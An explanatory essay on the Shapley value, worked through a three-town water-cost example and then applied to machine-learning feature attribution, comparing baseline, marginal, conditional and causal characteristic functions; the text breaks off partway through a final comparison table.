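# Shapley values and the choice of characteristic function in machine-learning attribution and resource allocation

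## Cooperative games, characteristic functions and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might divide the result. Its best-known rule of division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The rule gives each participant the average of what it adds to the group, over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Economists have used it to divide the joint costs of water projects, and political scientists have used it to measure the power of parties in a parliament. In machine learning, the participants are often the input features of a model, and the total to divide is the model's prediction. *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij's (2026) notes from a Harvard course, introduces the Shapley value for this purpose.

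Any such division depends on two choices: what each smaller group is assumed to achieve without the rest, and which rule turns those figures into shares.

### Three towns and a water bill

A small example from Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, is enough to introduce the whole vocabulary. Three neighbouring towns, A, B and C, each need a fixed quantity of water. They can build separate facilities or share one. The annual costs, in millions of dollars, are these:

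| Towns served | Least cost |
|---|---|
| A | 6.5 |
| B | 4.2 |
| C | 1.5 |
| A and B | 10.3 |
| A and C | 8.0 |
| B and C | 5.3 |
| A, B and C | 10.6 |

The towns are the *players*. Any subset of them is a *coalition*, and all three form the *grand coalition*. The table is the *characteristic function*, which assigns each coalition a number called its worth. The usual notation for the worth of a coalition S is v(S) when the players divide a gain and c(S) when they divide a cost. The empty coalition has worth zero. Three players make seven non-empty coalitions, and n players make 2ⁿ − 1, so the table roughly doubles in size with each new player.

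Young and colleagues define each entry c(S) as the least it would cost to give the members of S the same service, regardless of how the others get theirs. The entry for A and C is 8.0 because town B lies between them, which would make a joint plant for the pair expensive, so their cheapest option is to build one plant each (6.5 + 1.5). Under this definition, serving two separate groups together never costs more than serving them apart, because separate service remains an option. Three separate plants would cost 12.2 million and the joint plant costs 10.6 million, so cooperation saves 1.6 million a year.

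An *allocation rule* turns a characteristic function into one share for each player. A crude rule could ignore most of the table and divide the 10.6 million by population. Town A would then pay 7.067 million, B 2.827 million and C 0.707 million. A can supply itself for 6.5 million, so it would have good reason to refuse.

A rule that uses the other entries needs a measure of what each town adds. The *marginal contribution* of a player to a coalition is the change in worth when the player joins it, v(S with i) − v(S). Town B costs 4.2 million to serve on its own. If A already has a plant, adding B raises the cost by 3.8 million, from 6.5 to 10.3 million. Adding B to C also costs 3.8 million, but adding B to A and C together costs only 2.6 million. The cost of serving B therefore depends on which towns are already served.

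### Six joining orders

Shapley's solution is to let the players sign up one at a time, charge each of them its marginal contribution on arrival, and average over all possible orders. Take the order A, B, C. Town A arrives first and needs a plant for 6.5 million. Extending it to B brings the cost to 10.3, so B owes 3.8 million. Extending it again to C brings the cost to 10.6, and C owes 0.3 million. In the reverse order C pays 1.5 million, B again pays 3.8 million and A, arriving last, pays 5.3 million. All six orders look like this:

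| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| C, B, A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 36.2 | 21.2 | 6.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |

Every row adds up to the final bill of 10.6. Within a row, each town pays the difference between the cost after its arrival and the cost before it, so the intermediate costs cancel, leaving the final bill whatever the figures are. The average of the rows therefore adds up to the bill too.

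A and C each save 0.467 million compared with going alone, and B saves 0.667 million. B saves the most because no coalition saves anything without it. A and C save the same amount because they add the same savings to every coalition, although A's bill is almost six times as large as C's.

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) presents the random order as a probability model that makes the value convenient to calculate. It isn't meant to describe how the towns really sign up.

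### The general formula

Listing orders gets out of hand quickly, since n players can line up in n! ways (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). Many orders give the same marginal contribution, though, and the usual formula groups them. For player i,

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and s is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can arrive in s! different sequences, and the n − s − 1 players who come after i can follow in (n − s − 1)! sequences.

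For town A, the formula has four terms. A comes first in a third of the orders, after B alone in a sixth, after C alone in a sixth, and last in a third. Its share is therefore 6.5/3 + 6.1/6 + 6.5/6 + 5.3/3 = 6.033, the same as in the table.

Averaging over orders gives each size of coalition the same total weight. Acharya and de Raaij explain why this is preferable to a plain average over the coalitions a player might join. With many players, almost all coalitions contain close to half the players, so a plain average would nearly ignore very small and very large coalitions. The shares from a plain average can also fail to sum to the total cost. For the three towns, averaging over the four coalitions each might join gives shares of 6.1, 3.6 and 1.1 million, a total of 10.8 million, which is 0.2 million more than the plant costs. The plain average is called the Banzhaf value, and people use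 it where the shares need not sum to a fixed total.

### Four axioms and one rule

So far the Shapley value is one reasonable procedure among several. Its special standing comes from a theorem. Shapley wrote down conditions, or axioms, that a fair rule might satisfy, and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. In their modern form there are four:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up exactly to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition N.
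- **Symmetry.** If two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, their shares are equal.
- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- **Additivity.** If v and w are two characteristic functions for the same players, each player's share in v + w is the sum of the player's shares in v and in w.

Additivity is the least familiar of these. Suppose the water bill has a construction part and a pumping part, each with its own table of costs. Under additivity, each town pays the same whether the towns divide the two parts separately or divide the combined bill. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, mentions another interpretation, in which a coin toss decides which of two games the players will face. The value of this gamble to each player is the average of that player's values in the two games.

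"Efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*. It requires the players' shares to add up to the value of the grand coalition, which they can do even when forming that coalition is wasteful. In an example from Acharya and de Raaij, three students want to share a taxi. Separate rides would cost 10, 15 and 8 dollars, while one taxi for all three would cost 40 dollars because of a long detour. Two of the students could save 6 dollars by riding together, but the grand coalition saves nothing, so "efficient" shares of the saving sum to zero.

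Shapley's 1953 theorem is that exactly one allocation rule, the average over joining orders, satisfies all four axioms. The original statement, as reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, has three axioms, with a single efficiency condition covering both efficiency and the null player. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley proved the result for superadditive games, those in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Later restatements, such as the one in Feys's *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026), cover all characteristic functions.

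The proof is short enough to work through using the water bill. It first splits the table into *dividends*, an idea of the economist John Harsanyi. A single player's dividend is that player's worth. A larger coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For the towns, the single dividends are 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5. Towns A and B together cost 10.3 million instead of 10.7 million, so their dividend is −0.4, a saving that exists only when both take part. The pair B and C also has a dividend of −0.4, and the pair A and C has a dividend of zero. The seven dividends must sum to 10.6, the total cost for all three towns, so the three-town coalition has a dividend of −0.8.

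We can treat each dividend as a separate game. In the game for A and B, any coalition that contains both towns has worth −0.4, and every other coalition has worth zero. C is a null player here and gets nothing. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares sum to −0.4. Each town must therefore get −0.2. The same reasoning applies to every dividend, so its members split it equally and outsiders get none of it. By additivity, a player's share in the full game is the sum of its shares in these separate games. Town A pays 6.5 − 0.2 − 0.267 = 6.033 million, town B pays 4.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.267 = 3.533 million, and town C pays 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.267 = 1.033 million.

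This shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The average over orders satisfies them all. It is efficient because the marginal contributions in each order cancel to leave the value of the grand coalition. Swapping two interchangeable players in every order changes nothing, a null player contributes zero in every order, and the marginal contributions in v + w are the sums of those in v and in w. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, give the general formula, in which a player's Shapley value is the sum, over all coalitions containing the player, of each coalition's dividend divided by its number of members.

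No two towns have the same costs throughout, and none is a null player, so efficiency is the only axiom that restricts the division of this cost table taken alone. The other three determine the answer only because the rule must also satisfy them on other games, including the artificial ones that the proof uses. The axioms are conditions on a rule across a whole class of games, so nobody can test them by looking at a single division.

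Dropping any one of these axioms allows other rules. Without efficiency, the plain average over coalitions qualifies. Without symmetry, the towns could always charge in the fixed order A, B, C, with shares of 6.5, 3.8 and 0.3 million. Without the null-player axiom, a rule can divide part of the total equally and the rest by Shapley's method, so that even a player who contributes nothing receives something. Feys studies this family of rules. Without additivity, one alternative is the nucleolus, which makes the worst-treated coalition as well off as possible. Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least normative content. Young, the first author of the water study, showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can be singled out without assuming additivity, by requiring efficiency, symmetry and that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

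### Leave-one-out scores

A much simpler measure of what a player adds is the *leave-one-out score*, also known as counterfactual impact. It is the player's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others, v(N) − v(N without i). It takes one subtraction for each player. For the towns:

- A: 10.6 − 5.3 = 5.3
- B: 10.6 − 8.0 = 2.6
- C: 10.6 − 10.3 = 0.3

The sum is 8.2 million, so charging these amounts would leave the plant 2.4 million short. Hart notes that paying everyone their last marginal contribution generally does not add up to the total. Here the sum falls short because each calculation treats a different town as the last to join, though only one can be, and credits it with all the economies of scale that the earlier towns made possible. Charging every town as if it came first would collect 12.2 million, which is more than the plant costs.

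When the total is a gain, leave-one-out scores can add up to more than the total. The three towns' scores, measured as savings, are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 million, which sum to 4.0 million, but the actual saving is 1.6 million. The scores can also all be zero. If either of two players could do a whole job alone, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, while the Shapley value gives each player half the value of the job.

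The scores are still correct, but they are suited to a different question, and using them to divide a total causes problems. If the towns are deciding whether to let B into a plant that A and C will use in any case, the relevant figure is the extra cost of serving B, 2.6 million, not B's Shapley share of 3.533 million.

### The core

Town A objected to the population rule because it could do better alone, and groups of towns can object for the same reason. The *core* is the set of allocations under which no coalition would do better on its own. The members of every coalition S must together receive at least v(S) when a gain is divided, or pay at most c(S), the coalition's *stand-alone cost*, when a cost is divided. Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and its definition within game theory to Donald Gillies in 1959.

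The Shapley shares of the water bill pass all six tests:

| Coalition | Shapley shares together | Stand-alone cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.033 | 6.5 |
| B | 3.533 | 4.2 |
| C | 1.033 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 9.567 | 10.3 |
| A and C | 7.067 | 8.0 |
| B and C | 4.567 | 5.3 |

Young and colleagues show that the same conditions also set a minimum payment for each player. If A and B together pay no more than 10.3 of the 10.6 million, then C pays at least 0.3 million, which is its leave-one-out cost. In any core allocation, a player therefore pays at least its leave-one-out cost and at most its stand-alone cost. Town A must pay between 5.3 and 6.5 million, B between 2.6 and 4.2, and C between 0.3 and 1.5. The core is wide enough to include even the division that gives B the entire saving, with A paying 6.5, B 2.6 and C 1.5 million.

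The Shapley value is in the core here because the savings are *convex*, meaning that the amount a town adds to a coalition's savings never shrinks as the coalition grows. Town A adds nothing when it joins C, 0.4 million when it joins B, and 1.2 million when it joins both. Czarnecki and colleagues restate the known result that the Shapley value of a convex game is in the core.

There is no such guarantee for other games, and some have an empty core. Young and colleagues observe that the core would have been empty if the joint plant had cost 12.0 million. The limits for the three pairs add up to 23.6 million and count every town twice, so the most the towns could jointly accept is 11.8 million. At 12.0 million, it would be cheaper for A to build alone and for B and C to share a plant, for a total of 11.8 million. In Serrano's example, three players vote and any two can win a prize of 1. However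 they divide the prize, some pair gets less than the 1 it could take for itself. The Shapley value still exists and gives each player a third.

### What the theorem takes as given

Every result above takes v(S) as given for every coalition S. In the 1967 paper, Shapley begins the definition of the value with the words "given the characteristic function", after warning that such a function does not always describe the game adequately. Shapley meant v(S) to be what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, which is too pessimistic if carrying out their worst threats would also hurt them. Using a single number per coalition also assumes that the players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely to each other, as they can with money.

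The Shapley axioms determine a unique value partly because a characteristic function records only what each coalition is worth. In *Bargaining with transfers*, Curello and Jindani (2025) consider two towns that must choose a site for a park, and they record what every site is worth to each town, including the site the towns will reject. In that setting, seven axioms, including efficiency and additivity, still leave one number undetermined, the discount applied to a town's claim when it rests on an inefficient site.

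In the water bill example, changing a single entry of the characteristic function changes every town's share. The cost for A and C is 8.0 million because the two towns, left to themselves, would build separate plants. Suppose an analyst instead takes "coalition" to mean that A and C must share one plant, and estimates its cost at 9.0 million. The joint plant for all three towns still costs 10.6 million, and nobody will build the one for A and C. But the Shapley shares for A, B and C move to 6.2, 3.2 and 1.2 million. B now pays a third of a million less each year, and A and C each pay a sixth of a million more. Both divisions follow the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms do not determine which of the two amounts B should pay.

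Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the axioms govern only how the worths of coalitions combine into shares, and that "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". "Value function" is the usual name for the characteristic function in machine learning. An engineer can estimate the cost of a water plant for two towns, but a predictive model normally needs all of its inputs at once. To compute the worth of a coalition of features, someone must first decide what to give the model in place of the missing ones.

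## What it means for a feature to be missing

Suppose a model estimates the cost of insuring a person from two features, their age and whether they hold a driving licence. The worth of the coalition that contains only age should be the model's prediction for someone whose age we know and whose licence status we don't. But the model's formula has a term for the licence, so we have to supply some value for it.

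When a person's licence status is missing, an analyst could enter a fixed value, such as "no licence". They could also average the model's predictions over the licence status of everybody in the data, or only of people of the same age. If the person is twelve, averaging over everybody means running the model on many inputs that describe a twelve-year-old with a licence. Rozenfeld (2024) uses this example in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* to illustrate a problem that comes up whenever features are correlated.

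### Four characteristic functions

Here f is the model, x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, S is the coalition of known features, and R is the set of remaining features, which are missing. Capital X is a random draw from the data, and E is an average over such draws.

*Baseline replacement* takes the missing values from one fixed reference input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

*Marginal expectation* averages the prediction over the missing features as they occur in the data overall, regardless of the known ones:

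v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

*Conditional expectation* averages over the values that are likely given the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The causal version averages over the values that would follow if somebody set the known features by hand:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. Rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't change the chance of rain. An average conditional on a low reading would therefore include more rain than usual, while an average after an intervention on the needle would include the usual amount.

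When no features are known, v is the prediction for the baseline input under the baseline rule and the average prediction under the other three, so the empty coalition no longer has a worth of zero. The Shapley shares therefore add up to the difference between f(x) and the empty coalition's worth.

Baseline replacement gives the same shares as marginal expectation if the baseline is drawn at random from the data and the resulting shares are averaged, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. When several features are missing, an analyst must still choose whether to draw their values together from one data point or separately from several. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 0.5 if the two values come from the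 same data point and 0.25 if they are drawn separately, so the choice also changes the total to be divided among the features.

The terminology in this literature is confusing. Marginal expectations are also called "interventional" and "off-manifold", and conditional expectations are also called "observational" and "on-manifold". "Interventional" usually does not refer to the causal version above, for a reason found in the main argument for marginal expectations.

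### A model that uses one of two correlated features

Take the model f(x) = x₁. It has two input features and returns the first. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If feature 2 has the value x₂, the expected value of feature 1 is ρx₂. With a baseline of zeros, the coalitions have these worths:

| Known features | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
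|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | ρx₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| **Share of feature 1** | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − ρx₂/2 |
| **Share of feature 2** | 0 | 0 | ρx₂/2 |

With two players there are only two joining orders. Under the conditional rule, feature 2 adds ρx₂ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is ρx₂/2. When x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the prediction is 1. The marginal rule divides it into shares of (1, 0) for features 1 and 2, and the conditional rule divides it into (0.6, 0.4).

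The whole difference comes from one entry, the worth of feature 2 alone. In the causal version, that entry depends on why the features are correlated. If feature 2 influences feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 raises the expected value of feature 1 to 0.8, and the shares are (0.6, 0.4). If feature 1 influences feature 2, or a third variable influences both, setting feature 2 does not change feature 1, and the shares are (1, 0).

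When ρ = 0, all the versions agree in this example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the general rule that the marginal and conditional characteristic functions coincide only when the features are independent. Real features seldom are independent, so the two functions usually differ.

### The causal argument for marginal expectations

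Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known family of these methods, in 2017. They defined the worth of a coalition as a conditional expectation. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so their software approximated them with marginal expectations, treating the features as independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that these improvements were a mistake, because the approximation had been the right quantity from the start. They reason that an attribution should identify the inputs responsible for the model's output, and that responsibility is a causal matter. The relevant causal system is the model. Although a person's real age and licence status depend on each other, the model's two inputs don't, because anyone can type a new age and leave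 the licence field unchanged.

Janzing and colleagues therefore treat the features of the real person and the inputs of the model as separate variables. Intervening on some inputs leaves the others with their ordinary distribution, so the average prediction afterwards equals the marginal expectation. This is where the name "interventional" comes from. The argument doesn't require knowing how age and licences affect each other in the world, which is a considerable practical advantage. In the example, typing a different number into field 2 never changes the output of f(x) = x₁, so by this argument field 2 should receive no attribution.

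They also ran experiments, which add less than the argument does. They drew random linear models with three or ten correlated features, fixed some coefficients at zero, and compared both kinds of share with a benchmark, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. They did the same with 1,000 small linear models fitted to smartphone sensor data. The marginal shares were close to the benchmark, and the conditional shares were often far from it. But for a linear model the marginal share equals the benchmark, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore measure how far apart the two kinds of share are, and give a reader who rejects the benchmark no reason to prefer marginal shares.

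### Credit for features the model does not use

In the example, the conditional rule gives 0.4 of the prediction to a feature that has no effect on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model that predicts disease progression from ten features, fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients. The fitting method set seven coefficients to zero, but the conditional rule still gave those seven features nonzero shares. Someone using this rule to check whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

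Feature 2's nonzero share is consistent with the null-player axiom. That axiom concerns the characteristic function v, and under the conditional rule feature 2 contributes to v because knowing it moves the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8. The share does violate a similar condition on the model f, that a feature absent from the formula should get a zero share, but Shapley's theorem does not guarantee that condition.

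A second example from Sundararajan and Najmi uses the model f = 100x + y and three equally common data points, where (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The conditional share of y is about +16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 therefore raises the prediction by 1 but turns y's share from positive to negative. The share changes sign because y = 1 is a sign that x might be 0, which would make the prediction much lower. These shares make sense as a description of the data, but they are likely to mislead people about a model that simply adds y.

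They prefer baseline replacement. They restate the axioms as conditions on f and add two more. The first requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the shares. The second requires that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its share. Only the Shapley value with baseline replacement satisfies all these axioms together with some technical conditions.

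That uniqueness result suits this purpose better than the original theorem because it covers the step from model to game. It still holds only for a given baseline. If the baseline in the example had x₁ = 0.5 instead of 0, feature 1 would get 0.5 instead of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for features the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only those the applicant can. Where no baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over many, which leads back to marginal expectations.

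### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal expectations is that filling in missing features without regard to the known ones produces combinations that never appear in the data, such as a twelve-year-old driver. A model's output for such inputs may be close to arbitrary because its training never covered them. Baseline replacement has the same weakness. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, credits Kjersti Aas and colleagues as the first to identify the problem and offer a remedy.

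Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) develop the objection furthest in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The *data manifold* is the part of the input space where real data lie. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a marginal calculation keeps some pixels of one digit and fills in the rest from others, producing images that don't look like any digit.

Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on an artificial problem with a known answer. Each of 10,000 data points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, and only this mismatch made the point an outlier. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest shares. Marginal explanations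 were wrong a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

When every feature in a coalition equals 1, a marginal calculation fills in the other features from a random data point, whose hidden value is 0 about half the time. The detector then correctly reports an outlier, but the calculation created it. The test favours conditional expectations, because the outliers consist only of broken correlations and the researchers knew the exact distribution to average over. Even so, I consider it good evidence that splicing data points together can ruin an explanation of a perfectly accurate model.

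Their other experiment tested whether a model could conceal its dependence on a feature. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal share for sex was zero, but the conditional shares were nearly the same for both networks.

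In the running example, if ρ = 1, the two features are always equal, so the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ agree on every input that can occur. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the marginal shares are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while the conditional shares are (0.5, 0.5) for both. A developer could therefore hide a model's reliance on feature 1 from the marginal shares by rewriting the model in terms of feature 2.

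Sundararajan and Najmi consider credit for unused features, such as the 0.4 here, a defect, whereas Frye and colleagues think it exposes a hidden dependence. A positive conditional share for sex can mean that a model has reconstructed sex from other features, or that it uses something legitimate that happens to differ between men and women, and an auditor can't tell which from the share alone. A marginal share of zero shows that the sex field has little or no influence on the output, but not whether the model gets the same information elsewhere.

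### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that neither marginal nor conditional expectations are right in general. They recommend marginal expectations for learning how a particular model behaves, and conditional expectations for learning about the data when it matters little which model was fitted. They support each recommendation with an experiment.

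For the model half, they used loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to fit a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. A better explanation should lower the prediction faster. The marginal ranking lowered it much faster than the conditional ranking, which placed some features with little or no weight in the model near the top.

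As with Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the outcome was close to certain in advance. In a logistic regression the log odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal share. No other ranking could therefore do better on this test. The test also changes one input field at a time, whereas an applicant who really raised their income would probably see other features change too.

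For the data half, they used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and created an artificial drug response by summing those genes' activity and adding random noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking at each point down the list, and both did better than a random order.

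When several genes are strongly correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may drop the causal gene. Conditional shares help here by giving some credit to the dropped genes. Chen and colleagues repeated the test using marginal shares with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features, and recovered the causal genes about as well. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. Anyone interested mainly in the data may do better to change the model than the characteristic function.

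Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but including it as a player gave it a substantial conditional Shapley value and reduced the values of the other four features. They suggest this could help to detect a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

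Frye and colleagues define "true to the data" more exactly. If a model predicts the outcome as well as possible, the conditional worth of a coalition equals the best prediction anyone could make from those features alone. To check this, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features in a survey of drug use, then used Shapley's method to divide the gain in accuracy among the features. The resulting shares agreed with the conditional shares of the single full model. Conditional shares therefore measure how informative each feature is about the outcome, though for a poor model they also reflect the model's errors.

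The distinction has remained useful for sorting out what people want. Its one serious gap is that "the data" covers both correlations and causes.

### When knowing more points the wrong way

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) consider a blood glucose test on patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the grams of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of the patients have the disease. When they use conditional expectations to explain the best possible prediction of diabetes, a large breakfast gets a negative share, as if it protected against diabetes.

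In their figures, an average breakfast has 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25 grams, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. One patient ate 85 grams and had a reading of 129. That reading is exactly halfway between the typical readings with and without the disease, so on its own it leaves the probability of disease at 15%. Knowing only the breakfast also leaves it at 15%. Knowing both lowers it to 0.3%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. The reading and the breakfast each get a share of about −7.3 percentage points.

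The arithmetic is correct, and breakfast is informative once the reading is known, but its share doesn't show what causes diabetes. Using marginal expectations doesn't avoid this problem, because a good predictor has to correct for breakfast, so its formula gives carbohydrate a negative effect.

Martin and Haufe propose observing the feature under study while setting the others by intervention. Setting the glucose reading by hand would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast would carry no information and get a share of zero. This fixes the example, but a feature's contribution then depends on which feature is under study and which ones form the background. The shares therefore don't come from a single characteristic function, and they may not add up to the total change in the prediction. For the patient above, the reading still gets −7.3 points and breakfast gets none,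 which leaves half of the fall from 15% to 0.3% unassigned.

### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep a characteristic function but build causal relationships into it. They use the causal version given earlier, with the intervention taking place in the world. They accept Janzing and colleagues' argument for using interventions but reject the separation of the model's inputs from the real features. They think a person who asks why a prediction is high usually wants to know about the world as well as the input fields.

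One of their examples fits the model f(x) = x₁. Feature 1 is the temperature, feature 2 is the season, and the prediction is the number of bicycles rented that day. The model uses only the temperature, but the season affects the temperature. When a feature joins a coalition, its *direct effect* is the change from entering its value in the model while the missing features keep their distribution. Its *indirect effect* is the further change from the resulting shift in that distribution.

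When x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the season has an indirect effect of 0.8 if it joins first, because it raises the expected temperature. If it joins second, it adds nothing, because the temperature is already known. Its share is the average, 0.4, all of it indirect. The temperature has a direct effect of 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its share is 0.6.

These are the same shares as under the conditional rule, but the agreement depends on the direction of the arrow:

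| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 influences feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Feature 1 influences feature 2 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| A third factor influences both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Each influences the other | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The marginal and conditional columns never change because neither rule uses information about causes. Marginal shares include only direct effects, while conditional shares treat every correlation as an influence. Another option, counting only the joining orders in which causes precede effects, would give the season 0.8 and the temperature 0.2.

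Heskes and colleagues tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with a model that used the date, the season and four weather measurements. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperatures were 13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Thirteen degrees is cool for early October and mild for December. The marginal shares were nearly the same for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal shares divided the credit between season and temperature differently for the two days.

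Heskes and colleagues argue that the causal explanation is better because people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal, and what is normal depends on the season. This argument seems right for someone planning a rental business. For an engineer checking the model, the marginal explanation is more accurate, because the model processed two days that differed only in season in much the same way. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to establish whether people find causal shares more useful.

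The causal version requires someone to specify how the features affect one another. A full causal diagram is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues require only a rough order, such as date before season before weather, and a judgement for each group of features on whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence explains the remaining correlation. These judgements change the shares, as the table shows, and data on the features alone often can't settle them. In the talk *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur (2025), a co-author of Heskes, mentions a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic differences in the United States that used three plausible causal graphs. When nobody knows which graph is correct, it is probably most honest to report the shares under each one.

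### The argument since 2020

Most later papers argue for either marginal or conditional expectations. Rozenfeld argues for marginal expectations by interpreting conditional shares causally. In the running example, if feature 1 influences feature 2, counting only the order in which the cause joins first gives shares of (1, 0). If feature 2 influences feature 1, the same method gives (0.2, 0.8). The average of the two is (0.6, 0.4), which is the conditional answer. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule is unsound because it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. On this view, impossible inputs are a practical problem that better data or better-behaved models can reduce.

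The identity is correct, but it proves less than Rozenfeld wants. Any two-player Shapley value is the average of a player's marginal contributions in the two joining orders, and a defender of conditional shares can reject a causal interpretation of each order. Frye and colleagues, for example, present conditional shares as measures of information. There are surely many people who read conditional shares as causal effects, and the argument does work against them.

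By contrast, *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional expectations, arguing that baseline and marginal methods give too much weight to a model's algebraic form and too little to the statistics of the data. The earlier example of f = x₁ and f = x₂ illustrates the same point.

Il Idrissi and colleagues want shares that follow the algebraic form even when features are correlated. Their example is f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with the same two correlated normal features. The natural division, they suggest, gives each feature its own term and half of the product. Conditional expectations give something else. For feature 1 the share is

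x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (ρ/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1)

and the share of feature 2 has the same form with the features exchanged. In geometric terms, a conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection: it finds the function of the known features that comes closest to the model on average. With correlated features, that closest function absorbs part of the effect of the missing ones. Il Idrissi and colleagues propose to use oblique projections, which meet the same spaces of functions at a different angle chosen to allow for the dependence. They report that the extra term then disappears, leaving x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and x₂ + x₁x₂/2.

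At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.8 the prediction is 5, and the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 3 | 2 | 5 |
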